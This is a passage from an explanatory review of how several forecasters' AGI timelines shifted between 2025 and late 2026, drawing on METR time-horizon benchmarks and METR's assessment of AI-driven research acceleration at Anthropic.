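Kokotajlo also moved his median for AGI in August, from 2028 to the end of 2029. He had said in the spring that if the time-horizon trend was already accelerating, this would be clear by summer and his timelines would shorten. According to the AI Futures Project, he announced the new median after a conversation with Greenblatt, recommended Greenblatt's post, and agreed with its direction but not its exact numbers.

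Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about whether progress would accelerate. On Greenblatt's trend, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 170 days. Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that acceleration would cut the average doubling time to 85 days over the period before AI reached month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt put this at 10% or 15%. With 85-day doublings, AI would reach those tasks in August 2027, two years earlier than on Greenblatt's trend. Greenblatt argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and that people need different skills for a project of several months than for a task of a day or a week. He therefore expected little acceleration until AI could handle projects of at least several months. Kokotajlo also expected a shorter gap between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering.

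### Why Greenblatt's dates and Jurkovic's don't line up

In March, Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI was early 2029, almost the same date by which Greenblatt gave full automation of AI R&D a 15% chance. The two forecasts are about different events, so the gap between 50% and 15% is not necessarily a disagreement. AI research was a tiny part of the remote labour covered by Jurkovic's definition of AGI, so an AI could meet that definition while still needing humans for the hardest research decisions. A commenter on Jurkovic's December 2024 post similarly argued that AI could take over ordinary remote software jobs without being able to automate R&D.

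AI might also automate AI research before it can do 95% of remote work. Automating AI research mostly requires skill with code, experiments and research judgement, while much remote work involves reading screens and clicking through ordinary programs. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because of the models' poor vision. If horizons on visual tasks also doubled every 170 days, they would be two and a half to three years behind. Jurkovic nevertheless expected AI to be able to do 95% of remote work soon after it automated AI research.

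Greenblatt's own forecasts also differ greatly by milestone. His median was January 2032 for AI that speeds up AI research as much as if every employee at a company worked ten times faster, and two years later for full automation. Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at practically all mental work, which is a higher bar than Jurkovic's 95%.

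## December 2025 to November 2026: a faster trend, a later median and a return to 2027

On 22 December 2025, exactly a year after publishing the three-year forecast, Jurkovic posted a new prediction on X. METR had just estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Jurkovic expected the horizon of the best models to double every four months from there, reaching 40 hours by the end of 2026 and 320 hours by the end of 2027.

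Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, that gives 38.5 hours, or roughly 40, after one year and about 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, after two. The older seven-month trend gives about 16 hours and 52 hours for the same two dates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Jurkovic's main expectation was therefore close to the top of Cotra's range.

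### How the time-horizon forecast has fared

The first new evidence favoured Jurkovic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If time horizons had doubled every four months from Opus 4.5's level, they would have reached 7.4 hours by then, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in March that the January forecasts already felt much too conservative. If horizons kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's level, they would pass 40 hours in September 2026.

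The measurement is very imprecise, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so horizons could have hardly grown since Opus 4.5, or could have already passed Jurkovic's figure for the end of the year. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly every task in METR's test.

In January 2026 METR also moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Jurkovic had based the forecast on the old version, so later scores are not strictly comparable with it. On the new version, the horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every four months, the pace Jurkovic had already assumed. The change was one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland in *Q1 2026 Timelines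 Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

METR was still using version 1.1 of its task suite in October 2026. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it can't settle Jurkovic's forecast of 40 hours for the end of 2026, let alone the 320 hours for 2027.

### A later median, and two verdicts on the 2025 predictions

That winter, Jurkovic, who posted on LessWrong as Nikola, gave a new median for AGI of around the end of 2029 in a comment for the site's review of posts from 2024. An edit to the original post on 12 February 2026 gave the same date. The new median was two years later than the first forecast, but less than a year later than the median of early 2029 reported in March 2025.

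Jurkovic called the 2025 predictions "pretty calibrated" in the comment and "a bit too bullish" in the edit. The comment deals with public attention and OpenAI's danger ratings as well as benchmarks, while the edit mentions only the quantitative predictions and their effects. The two mostly agree on the benchmarks, because the comment also says that Jurkovic's predicted scores were too high for FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld.

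At the end of the year, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still about four points short of Jurkovic's prediction for midsummer. Scores on RE-Bench reached the predicted level, but up to six months late. The miss on OSWorld is more surprising, because Jurkovic had deliberately set that forecast low. Jurkovic had also deliberately set the Cybench forecast low, and did not list it among the overestimates.

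Jurkovic's forecasts for the danger ratings were too low, so the errors were not all on the bullish side. The probabilities for the three ratings implied that OpenAI's models would reach 1.9 of them on average, and Jurkovic thought they had reached all three. Three events are far too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

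Being too bullish was also unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated progress only slightly.

### Why a faster trend came with a later date

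Jurkovic attributed the later median to benchmark results translating into smaller effects on the rate of AI progress and on adoption than expected. A forecast of this kind depends on how quickly scores rise and what score AGI requires. Faster growth brings the date forward, but if a given score has less practical effect than expected, AGI requires a higher score, which pushes the date back.

Judging by Jurkovic's own numbers, the horizon required for AGI may have become much longer. If horizons reach 320 hours at the end of 2027 and keep doubling every four months, they will double six more times by the end of 2029, reaching about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. In April 2025, Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of only about 250 hours. The two figures are for different milestones and different levels of reliability, and Jurkovic may have expected the trend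 to slow. Even so, the December forecast and the 2029 median are consistent only if AGI requires a horizon much longer than several weeks, or if growth slows a lot.

There was good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful the models were. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of the code projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Notes*. Reliability also lagged. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. That gap was tenfold, compared with fivefold in METR's original paper. Metavert calls the 80% figure the more useful guide to how much work people can hand to an agent without checking it.

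By April, two months after Jurkovic's edit, two of his co-forecasters had moved their forecasts in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and that progress in the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected.

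The commenter who separated remote software jobs from automated R&D was replying to this new median, and accepted the end of 2029 only under Jurkovic's definition of AGI. The commenter argued that much research involves low-level code, and that the best models still regularly made mistakes in the commenter's own physics simulations and multi-threaded programs. This is a fair reason to think automated research may come later than automated remote work, but it does not conflict with Jurkovic's view that AGI would soon follow automated research.

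### What METR's staff expected

Jurkovic had also informally polled METR's staff while an intern there. More than half had a median AGI date before the end of 2030, and Jurkovic's best guess was that about 80% had one before 2030. The question defined AGI as AI able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023, which is almost the same as Jurkovic's own definition.

The poll is weak evidence. Jurkovic said the method was not very robust, and he reported no distribution of answers. The staff also made their forecasts before the evidence from 2026 was available, and people who choose to work at METR may have unusually short timelines. Not everyone there expected AGI so soon. Two days before Jurkovic's February edit, according to METR, Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

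One commenter objected that answers to the question partly reflect people's disagreement about how hard remote jobs are, and suggested asking instead when AI will substantially speed up AI research. Jurkovic's forecast changed in November because of evidence about AI research.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 17 November 2026 Jurkovic edited the EA Forum copy of the original post, published under the name Nikola, to say that his median for AGI was back to around the end of 2027, "assuming no deliberate slowdown". The main cause was a METR report on research at Anthropic.

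This condition is new. Without it, the median would be somewhat later than the end of 2027, because Jurkovic considered a slowdown a real possibility. In another comment, Jurkovic put the chance of a sane global agreement on AI development above 20%.

METR published the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

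METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
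| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

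Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Some of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

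The acceleration is also hard to see from outside because the data that rule out a single jump come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace. Jurkovic, who was following public benchmarks in February 2026, had much less evidence.

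### From twice the progress to AGI in 2027

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI is helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithmic part speeds up, it has to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
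2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the boost has to keep growing, to perhaps ten times by now.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since the second step relies heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. Developers have also misjudged how much AI helps them before.

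Jurkovic's parameters from April 2025 show why such a finding might bring the forecast back to 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the April model, algorithmic progress is then 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4 times as fast. Jurkovic had put this multiplier at 1.1 in April 2025 and at 5.5 for a superhuman coder. With the coding mistake that titotal found corrected, the multiplier at a fraction p of the way between them is

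1 + 0.1 × 45ᵖ

which equals 2.4 when p is about 0.69. On this rough calculation, AI covered 69% of the distance in 19 months. At the same average pace, the rest takes a little over eight months, until July 2027. A superhuman coder by then would leave five months for AGI by the end of the year, which is plausible only if, as Jurkovic expects, AGI follows soon after AI automates AI research.

The result is sensitive to the weakest numbers in the report. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the date moves to about January 2028. If the right overall figure is 1.4 times, the estimate for all developers, and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, the date moves to July 2028. All three dates assume that the pace stays at its average since April 2025. A further speed-up would make them earlier.

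### The sequel and the responses

Four days before the edit, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. Jurkovic expected AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027, relying on a comparison by Greenblatt. METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount that the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach until around March 2027, so real progress was ahead of a scenario that Jurkovic called extremely bullish.

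This median excludes deliberate slowdowns, unlike the earlier one of mid-2029, so Jurkovic's view of the technology had changed less than the difference between the two medians suggests.

Jurkovic's advice changed more than his dates. In 2024 he had mainly wanted people to find safe ways of handing research over to AI agents. Now he wanted people without technical skills to prioritize getting a pause, or much slower development, within six to 12 months. He suggested they could press AI companies directly, or lobby California's government or, after a major incident, federal politicians. He wanted technical researchers outside the companies to work on measuring AI progress and the use of computing power, so that others could verify a pause.

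A reader objected that AI companies could leave California if it ordered a pause. Jurkovic replied that leaving would slow them down, because they would lose employees and probably months of progress, and that refusing to serve Californians would badly damage their business. Another reader raised hardware that can verify what a chip is doing. Jurkovic answered that this mattered for a global pause, but that outside evaluators with the kind of access companies had already granted would mostly be enough for an American one.

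Other forecasters also changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz made only minor changes and was surprised that the report surprised so many people.

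Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later saw two problems. First, the report is about automating AI research, which many people with long timelines already accept may come soon. Second, the findings have no bearing on the step those people doubt, which is that an AI that excels at AI research will quickly become as good at everything else. It may need data from other fields that are slow to collect. The objection also applies to Jurkovic's AGI median, since most remote labour has nothing to do with AI research. However, 95% of remote jobs is a lower bar than the superintelligence Tadepalli discusses.

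Tadepalli also objects that, although METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, companies use compute for experiments too. Tadepalli thinks more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it than METR guessed, and further acceleration depends more on how quickly Anthropic can get chips than on how good its models become.
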